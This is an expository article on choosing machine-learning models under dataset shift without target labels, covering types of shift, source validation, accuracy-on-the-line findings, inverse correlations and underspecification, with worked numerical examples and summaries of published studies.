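# Choosing models under dataset shift without labelled target data

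## Choosing a model when the labelled data come from somewhere else

Model selection means choosing one of several models trained for the same task. Developers usually set aside some labelled examples (inputs whose correct answers they know), run every model on them, and keep the most accurate one. This works when the set-aside examples resemble the data the model will be used on, but often they do not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on scenes from a game engine. The detector did very well on other rendered scenes but failed in a real car, because every rendered roadside had the same texture.

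The source domain is the distribution or distributions that the labelled training and validation data come from. The target domain is the distribution the chosen model will be used on, and the developer has no labels from it to guide the choice. Source validation means scoring models on held-out labelled examples from the source domain. The company above could have compared a hundred detectors this way without learning which would do best on a road.

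### What there is to choose

A candidate is any trained model that a developer could select. Candidates can differ in their training algorithm, hyperparameters, random seed and training step. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer must choose before training, while parameters are what the algorithm fits to the data. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives the maximum depth of a decision tree as an example of a hyperparameter. The random seed starts the random-number generator, and so determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The training step matters because developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and could select any of them.

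Even a small hyperparameter search can produce many candidate models. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, studied classifiers that diagnose disease from brain scans, chest X-rays and images of the retina. They ran each algorithm at three settings of one hyperparameter and saved 50 checkpoints per run, which gave 150 candidates per algorithm for each pairing of a source with a target. With repeats over data splits or seeds, the total passed 80,000 trained models, of which a hospital would use one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call the choice of hyperparameters "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", and argue that an algorithm without a stated selection method is incomplete.

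### Why a held-out set works when the domains match

Suppose a classifier has true accuracy *a* on some distribution, and a developer tests it on *n* fresh examples from that same distribution. Each answer is right with probability *a*, so the share of right answers is an unbiased estimate of *a*. Its standard deviation is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which never exceeds √(0.25/*n*). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* turns this into sample sizes. About 2,500 examples bring one standard deviation down to a percentage point, and 10,000 put the estimate within a point of the truth with 95% confidence. (A stricter bound, valid at any sample size, asks for about 15,000.)

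Comparing many candidates on one held-out set weakens the guarantee. If each of 20 candidates has a 5% chance of a misleading score, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misleading score is 64%. The winner's score also tends to overstate its performance, because a candidate with a lucky score is more likely to win. But these are sampling errors, and a larger held-out set reduces them.

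A larger held-out set does not correct for a difference between domains, because as *n* grows, the score approaches accuracy in the source domain, which may differ from accuracy in the target. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports that cross-validation, in which each part of the source data is held out in turn, gives a biased estimate even when only the mix of inputs changes. The study still tunes every method on source data alone, because a practitioner must do so before deployment.

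### How the domains can differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of an input *x* and its label *y*, written p_S(x, y) ≠ p_T(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommended this definition to a field that had no agreed vocabulary. Other authors had written of concept drift, changing environments and fracture points, and some definitions of "covariate shift" contradicted each other. The joint distribution factors as either p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and the common types of shift differ in which factor changes.

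**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. A cartoon cat still has the label "cat", and only the kind of picture has changed. This case is extreme because the source data contain no cartoons, so a score on photographs is not direct evidence about performance on cartoons.

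**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a January outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but a patient with a given X-ray is more likely to have it in January. If prevalence rises to 5%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia for every image by about 53, so an X-ray that implies a 2% probability of pneumonia in August implies about 52% in January.

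**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x) that occurs because the meaning of the labels has changed. The name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a system that learned one region's word will mislabel the same drink in another. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives a clinical example, in which hospitals in one project follow slightly different annotation policies or grading scales. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the pneumonia case shows, but that change follows entirely from the new label frequencies, whereas there is no such rule for working out the change under concept shift.

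Real deployments combine different kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men but used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients, so both the images and the anatomy change. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible to solve shifts in which both factors change at once.

Unlabelled inputs from the target do not determine which type of shift a developer faces. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even exact knowledge of p_S(x, y) and p_T(x) does not determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, unless an assumption about the shift determines p_T(y|x). In one of their examples, the same target inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift, and the classifier's error differs between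 the two. In the worst case, the inputs do not determine which candidate is best either. Suppose the labels are swapped in a cat-versus-dog task while the inputs stay the same. A classifier with accuracy *a* now has accuracy 1 − *a*, so the ranking of the candidates reverses. Every method of selection without target labels therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated.

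### What data the developer has

Domain generalization means training a model for a target domain from which no data at all are available. The developer has labelled examples, usually from several source domains such as different hospitals or styles of picture, and hopes that patterns shared across them will also hold in the target domain. The developer must also use these source data to choose between models, and can score candidates on held-out examples, hold out an entire source domain, or alter source data to imitate the expected shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed with three selection protocols, for this setting.

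Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The hospital that wants the classifier can supply its own scans, but not yet diagnoses for them. These scans make further methods possible: weighting source examples so that they resemble the target, estimating each candidate's target accuracy from its confidence on target inputs, or ranking candidates by the pattern of their predictions on those inputs. A score that ranks candidates without target labels is called a validator, and source validation is the simplest.

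A developer may train on source data alone and obtain unlabelled target inputs only when choosing a model. Xiong and colleagues also cover this case by running their validators on checkpoints of a model that was not adapted to the target.

### How accurate, and which is best

A developer facing a new domain may want to know how accurate a candidate model will be there, or which candidate will be the most accurate. People often confuse these questions, but answering one doesn't necessarily answer the other. In Raschka's example, three models have estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. A bias that lowers every estimate by ten points changes these to 65%, 60% and 55%. The 65% estimate is then badly wrong about the best model's accuracy, but a developer who picks the model with the highest estimate still chooses correctly because the ranking hasn't changed.

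In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original collection procedure for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran a decade's worth of classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers' ranking barely changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The former leader fell to third, though its accuracy of 72.2% matched the new leader's to one decimal place. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports more widely that the rankings of ImageNet-era models carried over from one dataset to another even though their accuracy figures did not.

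That is encouraging for source validation, but the new test set was meant to copy the old one, and the models tested on it ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images. A developer choosing among 150 checkpoints of one algorithm will often find many of them within a point or two of each other. Whether their ranking holds on the target then depends on how evenly the shift lowers their accuracy. If A leads B on the source, B overtakes A on the target exactly when A's loss of accuracy exceeds B's by more than A's lead, so a one-point lead is reversed if A loses just over one point more than B.

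### A worked example

For example, someone might be choosing between two image classifiers when 90% of the source images show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, but the target domain has 20% daytime scenes and 80% night scenes. Daytime images look alike in the two domains, as do night images, so each model's accuracy on daytime images and on night images is the same in both domains.

| | Day images | Night images | Source (90% day, 10% night) | Target (20% day, 80% night) |
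|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 94.2% | 67.6% |
| Model B | 94% | 80% | 92.6% | 82.8% |

On the source, A scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 and B scores 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 80 = 92.6, so source validation ranks A first by 1.6 points. On the target, A scores 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 60 = 67.6 and B scores 0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 80 = 82.8. A loses 26.6 points and B loses 9.8, a difference of 16.8 points, which is far more than A's lead on the source.

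If *q* is the share of night images, A's accuracy is 98 − 38*q* and B's is 94 − 14*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 1/6, so A is the better model when fewer than one image in six was taken at night. Source validation correctly ranked A above B on the source data, and a validation set of a million source images would only make the choice of A more certain.

This is a mild case of covariate shift, because the source contains night images, but too few. Importance weights correct the ranking by counting each held-out night image more and each day image less. A developer with unlabelled target images could work out these weights. A developer in the domain generalization setting would have no target images from which to learn that most are dark.

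### Measuring how well a selection method did

Researchers who study model selection have labels for the target data but hide them from the method they are testing. Choosing a model with those labels is called oracle selection. It gives the best result achievable from the available candidates, but it cannot be used in deployment. The selection gap is the best candidate's target accuracy minus the selected candidate's, in percentage points. In the day-and-night example, the gap is 82.8 − 67.6 = 15.2. For someone who chose the model that led on the old ImageNet test set, the gap on the new test set was below 0.1.

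Xiong and colleagues measured the gap in a medical study. On one pair of brain-scan collections, oracle selection across all algorithms reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on patients with and without the disease) of 93.2%, and source validation reached 84.4%. Over eleven pairs of source and target, the oracle averaged 84.5%, and the best validator for each pair averaged 78.2%. The true gap could be wider, because finding the best validator for each pair required target labels. It could also be narrower, because part of the oracle's lead on the brain scans is probably luck. Its score there is the highest of more than a thousand on about 100 target images, where the standard error at 90% accuracy is roughly three points.

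The selection gap depends on one pick, whereas rank correlation takes every candidate into account. Spearman's rank correlation compares each candidate's rank under the validator with its rank by true target accuracy. If there are *n* candidates without ties and *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

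A validator with a high rank correlation can still select a poor model. If a validator orders nine of ten candidates perfectly but ranks the worst one first, its rank correlation is 0.45, yet it selects the worst model. A validator that ranks the best candidate first and reverses the order of the other nine has a rank correlation of −0.45 but a selection gap of zero. Xiong and colleagues found a milder case on the same pair of brain-scan collections, with two validators that use unlabelled target images. ClassAMI had a higher rank correlation than InfoMax (0.24 against 0.16) but selected a less accurate model (81.0% against 83.2%).

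## How source accuracy and target accuracy are related across models

Source validation selects well if the models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. To check this, researchers train many models, score each one in both domains, and plot target accuracy against source accuracy with one point per model. If the points rise from left to right, the source ranking carries over to the target. A large study in 2021 found this upward trend on most of the shifts it tested, but another group found downward trends in 2022.

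### The case for source validation

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks. The models in each comparison were trained on the same source dataset but differed in architecture, hyperparameters, random seed and amount of training data.

The accuracies were plotted on the probit scale. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, the probit of an accuracy *a* is the *z* for which Φ(*z*) = *a*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so 84.1% is as far from 97.7% as it is from 50%. The probit scale has no upper limit, so it avoids the bend that the 100% limit on raw accuracy causes near the top of a trend.

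On that scale the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set made by the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
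| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

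On CIFAR-10 and several of the other shifts, changing the hyperparameters, training length or number of training examples only moved a model along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy.

If the models lie on a rising line, a developer can choose the one with the highest source accuracy even when accuracy drops sharply on the target. The line has the form Φ⁻¹(*a*_T) = *m*Φ⁻¹(*a*_S) + *c*, where *a*_S and *a*_T are a model's source and target accuracies. Φ and its inverse are both increasing functions, so if *m* is positive, the model with the highest *a*_S also has the highest *a*_T. The developer does not need to know *m* or *c*.

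Models scatter around the line, however, which matters when candidates are close. With an R² of 0.99, the standard deviation of the scatter is one tenth that of the target scores. If the target scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale, the scatter's is 0.06, or about 1.7 percentage points for a model near 80% accuracy. That is enough to reverse the target ranking of two checkpoints that differ by half a point on the source.

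Different families of models can also follow different lines. Miller and colleagues found that on the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Source validation can then rank the models within each family correctly but still misrank models across families.

### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues derived the line in a simple model with two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. Inputs of class *y* follow a normal distribution in *d* dimensions with mean *y*μ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀ*x*. Its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖)), so its probit accuracy is θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖).

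In the target, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Putting these into the same ratio gives

Φ⁻¹(*a*_T) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(*a*_S) + βθᵀΔ/(γσ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ. The second is small when *d* is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 97.7% source accuracy has about 91.9% target accuracy, and one with 84.1% has about 75.8%.

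The derivation assumes that Δ is independent of what the classifiers have learned. If the shift acts on the features that the more accurate models use most, the second term need not be small and can differ from model to model. The theory predicts a line when the target's covariance (the pattern of variances and correlations among input values) is a multiple of the source's. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel and 0.93 when noise of similar strength had the same covariance as the images.

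Their clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue in which a model has to detect tumours. The target images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

### Four other patterns

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) lists five patterns in how source and target accuracy are related across models. The first four came from a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, who had reported no case of the fifth.

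| Pattern | Explanation offered | Result of source validation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Selects a good candidate |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: the source data do not settle which features a model should use | Cannot separate candidates that differ on the target |
| Flat line at low target accuracy | Severe shift | Every candidate is poor |
| No trend | Underspecification, on a task that is also hard to learn | The source score carries little information |
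| Falling line | Misspecification: training rewards features that fail on the target | Selects a poor candidate systematically |

Teney and colleagues looked for cases in Camelyon17 where target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises across models. They started from ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image network, that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

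They then repeated the retraining with a method designed to make the models diverse. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together and penalises pairs of copies that are sensitive to the same features. For each training image, the method computes the gradient of each copy's top score with respect to the features. The penalty is the sum of the dot products between these gradients over all pairs of copies. This produced 24,000 more models.

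Models from different pretraining seeds had similar source accuracies but different target accuracies. Models that shared a pretraining seed but were trained for different numbers of epochs usually formed a line, with target accuracy falling as source accuracy rose. The diverse models covered a wider range and extended this line. In some plots, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

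The ordinary models differed so little in source accuracy that the slope was sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. For the diverse models, the researchers chose the penalty's weight and the number of copies to get a wide range of source accuracies. Models with lower source accuracy can therefore be better candidates for the target, but an ordinary hyperparameter search might not produce them.

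Experiments on five further datasets partly answer that concern, because they used only standard training methods, with ten seeds each and a score at every epoch:

- On abstracts of scientific preprints, which a small language model sorted into 172 subjects, the source and target came from different periods. There was a clear trade-off between source and target accuracy, both across epochs and across training methods.
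- On waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the pairing of bird and background reverses between training and test, there was again a clear trade-off.
- On online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not, the trade-off was pronounced for fully fine-tuned models and minimal for linear classifiers on frozen features.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods the line mostly rose, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
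- On hospital records used to predict readmission, the line mostly rose.

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse patterns, but the yearbook case is marginal. For waterbirds and the online comments, the target score was accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. That score can fall while average target accuracy rises, so these two results are less relevant to a developer who cares about the average.

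Teney and colleagues also argue that earlier studies missed falling lines because they compared too narrow a range of models. When they limited their own Camelyon17 results to ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all pretraining seeds in one plot, the falling lines disappeared and a vertical line remained, as in the Wenzel study. Trying many architectures does not necessarily help, since different architectures often learn similar features. A study that discards every model with less than the best source accuracy also removes the models that could reveal a trade-off.

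This explains the vertical line better than it explains the rising ones. Miller and colleagues varied the length of training by scoring networks after every epoch, on CIFAR-10 and several other shifts. The models stayed on the line, so some shifts do preserve the ranking.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a model has to sort images into two equally common classes using shape and colour. Shape indicates the right label for 80% of images in both domains. Colour indicates the right label for 90% of source images but only 10% of target images. A model that uses only colour scores 90% on the source, and a model that uses only shape scores 80%, so source validation selects the colour model. On the target, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model scores 80%, so the selection gap is 70 points.

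The falling line follows from how models that use both shape and colour resolve conflicts between them. Assume that the two cues err independently, and let *w* be the share of conflicts that a model resolves in favour of colour. On the source, both cues are right for 72% of images, only colour for 18%, and only shape for 8%, so source accuracy is 72 + 18*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 80 + 10*w*. On the target, both are right for 8%, only colour for 2%, and only shape for 72%, so target accuracy is 8 + 2*w* + 72(1 − *w*) = 80 − 70*w*. As *w* increases, target accuracy therefore falls by seven percentage points for each point that source accuracy rises.

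This can happen even if colour does not reverse. If colour indicates the right label for *r*% of target images, target accuracy is 80 + (*r* − 80)*w*, and each extra point of source accuracy changes target accuracy by (*r* − 80)/10 points. At *r* = 85, target accuracy rises with source accuracy, so selecting the colour model by source validation is still correct, although colour has become less reliable. At *r* = 50, where colour is useless, each extra source point lowers target accuracy by three points. The slope changes sign at *r* = 80, below which colour is less reliable than shape.

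The same setting can produce a vertical line. If colour were also right for 80% of source images, every value of *w* would give a source accuracy of 80%, but target accuracy would still range from 80% down to 10%. The setting can also produce the hump seen on Camelyon17. A model that guesses scores 50% in both domains, and it improves in both as it learns to use shape. If it then starts to favour colour, its source accuracy keeps rising while its target accuracy falls.

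### The trade-off in linear regression

Teney and colleagues derived a trade-off for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and squared error replaces accuracy. The outcome is *y* = γᵀ*x*_inv + ε, where *x*_inv are invariant features, whose relation to *y* is the same in both domains. (This γ is unrelated to the γ in the Gaussian model above.) Each spurious feature is a noisy copy of the outcome, *z* = *y* + αη, and the noise level α differs between domains.

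Adding a spurious feature always lowers the source error, because the regression can still fit everything it could before, and more. The target error is the sum of the lowest error that any linear model with those features could reach on the target and a penalty for using coefficients fitted on the source. Adding a feature lowers the first part, but the feature also contributes an amount proportional to (α_S² − α_T²)² to the penalty, where α_S and α_T are its noise levels in the source and target. If the noise level changes enough, the penalty exceeds the reduction in the first part, and target error rises while source error falls.

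Suppose there is one spurious feature, ε and η have variance 1, and the model already uses all the invariant features, which leaves a squared error of 1 in both domains. If α_S² = 0.25, the best source model moves its prediction a fraction *b* = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 of the way towards *z*. Its error in either domain is (1 − *b*)² + *b*²α², which on the source equals 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. This is a fifth of the error without the spurious feature, so selecting by source validation would clearly favour the model that uses it.

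If α_T² = 4, the error on the target is 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, well above the simpler model's error of 1. *z* is still useful on the target, since a regression fitted on target labels would give it a weight of 0.2 and reach an error of 0.8. The other 1.8 comes from using the weight fitted on source data instead. With these numbers, the model that includes *z* does worse than the simpler one once α_T² exceeds 1.5.

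*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition that covers both examples. Target accuracy stops rising with source accuracy when a non-causal correlation with the label reverses in the target, as it does for colour, or when its signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise, as happens with *z*.

Label errors can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed on synthetic and real data that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation negative. They also proved a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Developers with carelessly labelled source data therefore have another reason to distrust the source ranking.

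### Newer tests on images

Source and target accuracy are still positively correlated in recent image benchmarks, including *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models lost less accuracy in its tests. But in one family of vision transformers, size was negatively correlated with target accuracy (−0.36) after controlling for source accuracy. Source accuracy was therefore a better guide than size for choosing a model within that family.

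Across models, source and target accuracy can be positively correlated on a target dataset as a whole but negatively correlated on much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched for the target examples on which the two accuracies were most negatively correlated. For chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 over a subset of 1,000, about a sixth of the images.

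Any such search risks finding a pattern in noise, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models that were not used to choose the subset. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples. The size of the affected subset varied widely. It was only 6% of the target images for classifiers trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches.

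Source validation would still work well for a hospital whose patients resemble the whole X-ray collection, but it could fail for a clinic whose patients resemble the subset, where certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) were more common.

Salaudeen and colleagues found positive correlations even on these subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00, for vision-language models used without any training on the task. They do not take this as evidence of robustness, because the models were not trained for the task on either domain and may already have seen data from both, since the datasets are public.

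Fine-tuning can bring back the trade-off between source and target accuracy. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on training sets with varying proportions of images containing misleading cues. As the proportion rose, both models became more accurate on images with misleading cues, including types of cue not seen in training, and less accurate on images without misleading cues. A developer whose validation images contained few misleading cues would therefore tend to reject the models that were most accurate on images with such cues.

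### Newer tests on language models

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. They fine-tuned four OPT models and three OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on 128 examples from one of two source datasets. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy and tested it on seven other datasets, where guessing scores 50%. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

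With SNLI as the source, source validation selects OLMo2 32B, which scored 98.0%. It was the best model on five of the seven targets and came within two points of the best on a sixth. On the seventh, SciTail, it scored 60.7% against 76.8% for OPT 30B, a selection gap of 16.1 points.

With MNLI as the source, OPT 30B had a source accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 87.4% for OLMo2 32B. OPT 30B was the best model on three targets, but it trailed OLMo2 32B by 15 to 18 points on three others, including PAWS, where it was no better than guessing. Its lead on the source was much smaller than the variation between training runs, so choosing between the two models by source validation was effectively arbitrary, even though they behave very differently on new data.

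The OLMo2 and OPT models also fall on separate lines when PAWS is the target. Among the models trained on SNLI, the three OLMo2 models had the same accuracy ranking on PAWS as on SNLI. But all three were more accurate on PAWS than every OPT model, including OPT models with much higher source accuracy. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between source and target accuracy is −0.11 for PAWS and 0.93 for MNLI.

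Testing on one shifted dataset would not reliably have predicted the result on another. Boglioni and colleagues removed the part of each target score that source accuracy could predict, then correlated the remainders across checkpoints. For the same pair of targets, the correlation could be positive for one model and negative for another, with no clear trend by model size or source dataset. Their preliminary checks for whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining were mostly inconclusive.

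### What happens as the shift grows

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* measures how much source tuning helps at three levels of shift on the same seven datasets. At the first level, the training and test data come from the same distribution. Under soft shift, the target has a different mix of cases but mostly overlaps the source. Under hard shift, the target lies outside the range of the source data on five datasets. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old predicts the strength of older concrete. On the other two datasets, the target has new conditions, either a new engine fault or winter.

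The models predict a 95% interval, and the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. The researchers tuned eight methods with five seeds per dataset, which gave 280 cases at each level. For each case, they compared the improvement over default settings on source validation data with the improvement on test data.

| Shift | Rank correlation of the two improvements | Cases in which the tuned model beat the default |
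|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% |

Soft shift did not visibly weaken the relation between source and target results, but under hard shift source results did not predict target results at all. Tuning sometimes made the hard-shift score much better or much worse. Gaussian processes predict by comparing a new input with training inputs, and their kernel function sets how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. In one Gaussian process method, choosing the kernel by source validation made the hard-shift score 60% better on data about buildings' heating and 419% worse on data about ship engines. The choice of kernel matters most outside the region the source data cover, and the source data contain no information about that region.

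The correlation is modest even without a shift, so a shift could remove only a limited advantage from tuning on source data. The scores also evaluate intervals, so a ranking by accuracy might hold up better or worse.

### Whether a developer can tell in advance

Teney and colleagues suggested an informal ordering of the patterns by the size of the shift, with rising lines for small shifts, vertical and falling lines for larger ones, and flat lines for extreme ones. The regression results roughly fit this ordering, but size cannot fully explain the patterns. The two kinds of noise that Miller and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 were similar in strength, but only one preserved the line. In the shape-and-colour example, the direction of the line depends on which cue is more reliable in the target, and the images may look much the same either way.

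A developer also cannot safely assume that a new deployment will show a rising line because most benchmarks do. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift properly tests whether a model relies on spurious features. A strong rising line should not appear under those conditions, yet most leading benchmarks have one. They conclude that these benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts. The rising lines are still good evidence about shifts like the ones tested, such as later satellite images, but they are weak evidence about how often a cue that helps on the source data will fail in a new deployment.

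Unlabelled target data may show that something has changed without showing which model the change favours. In the example, shape and colour point to the same label for 74% of source images but only 26% of target images, so a developer would notice a change. But the unlabelled target images would be exactly the same if colour had stayed 90% reliable and shape had dropped to 20%, in which case the colour model would be the right choice. Every statistic of these images would also be the same, including how often the candidates agree with each other, which the agreement-on-the-line method uses. To choose between the models, the developer has to know something about why colour went with the label in the source and whether that reason still applies in the target.

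## Why identical training runs differ on the target

Training repeats are runs that use the same data, architecture and hyperparameters and differ only in their random seed. They usually have almost the same source accuracy, but their target accuracy can differ by several percentage points. The developer then has several candidates that look equally good and no target labels to tell them apart.

### Underspecification

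*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out source data. If the procedure responds only to source performance, nothing in it favours the predictor that also works on the target, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one it returns.

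The vertical line in the shape-and-colour example is such a case, because every model there has the same source accuracy whichever cue it follows.

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example from epidemiology that involves no neural network. In a standard epidemic model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 5 gives growth of about 10% a day, and so does β = 0.15 with *D* = 20. But infections peak at about 6% of the population in the first case and about 30% in the second. When the researchers fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the initial value of *D* used in the fitting.

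Underspecification differs from a conflict between the domains, in which the most accurate source model has to use a feature that fails on the target. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was informative in the source data, so every run that maximises source accuracy should learn to use it and do worse on patients without ink marks.

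Repeating the training can help to tell the two problems apart. A conflict lowers the target accuracy of every repeat in much the same way, so no repeat is a good choice and the developer needs different data or a different training procedure. Underspecification makes target accuracy vary between repeats, so some may be good, but source validation cannot identify them.

### Fifty networks from one procedure

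D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images, 30 times with different seeds and three ways of drawing the initial weights. They tested both groups of models on artificially damaged ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

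| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The standard deviation of accuracy across 50 ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies are roughly normal, the best and worst runs would be about 11 points apart. But the average run lost 56 points, so the seed affected only a small part of the drop.

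ImageNet accuracy was little help in finding the better runs. For the damaged images, every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and target accuracy contained zero, but fifty runs are too few to rule out a weak correlation. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71). ImageNet accuracy was therefore somewhat useful for choosing among the BiT runs.

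These results are consistent with the rising lines that Miller and colleagues found, because the repeats differed by only tenths of a point on the source, too little to stand out from the scatter around a line.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a system designed for clinics. They fine-tuned a network to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal images, using ten different seeds, and tested each run on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was still significant in a test that allowed for sample size (*p* = 0.007).

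Two of these models also had almost the same calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual disease rates) on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer more or fewer patients depending on the seed.

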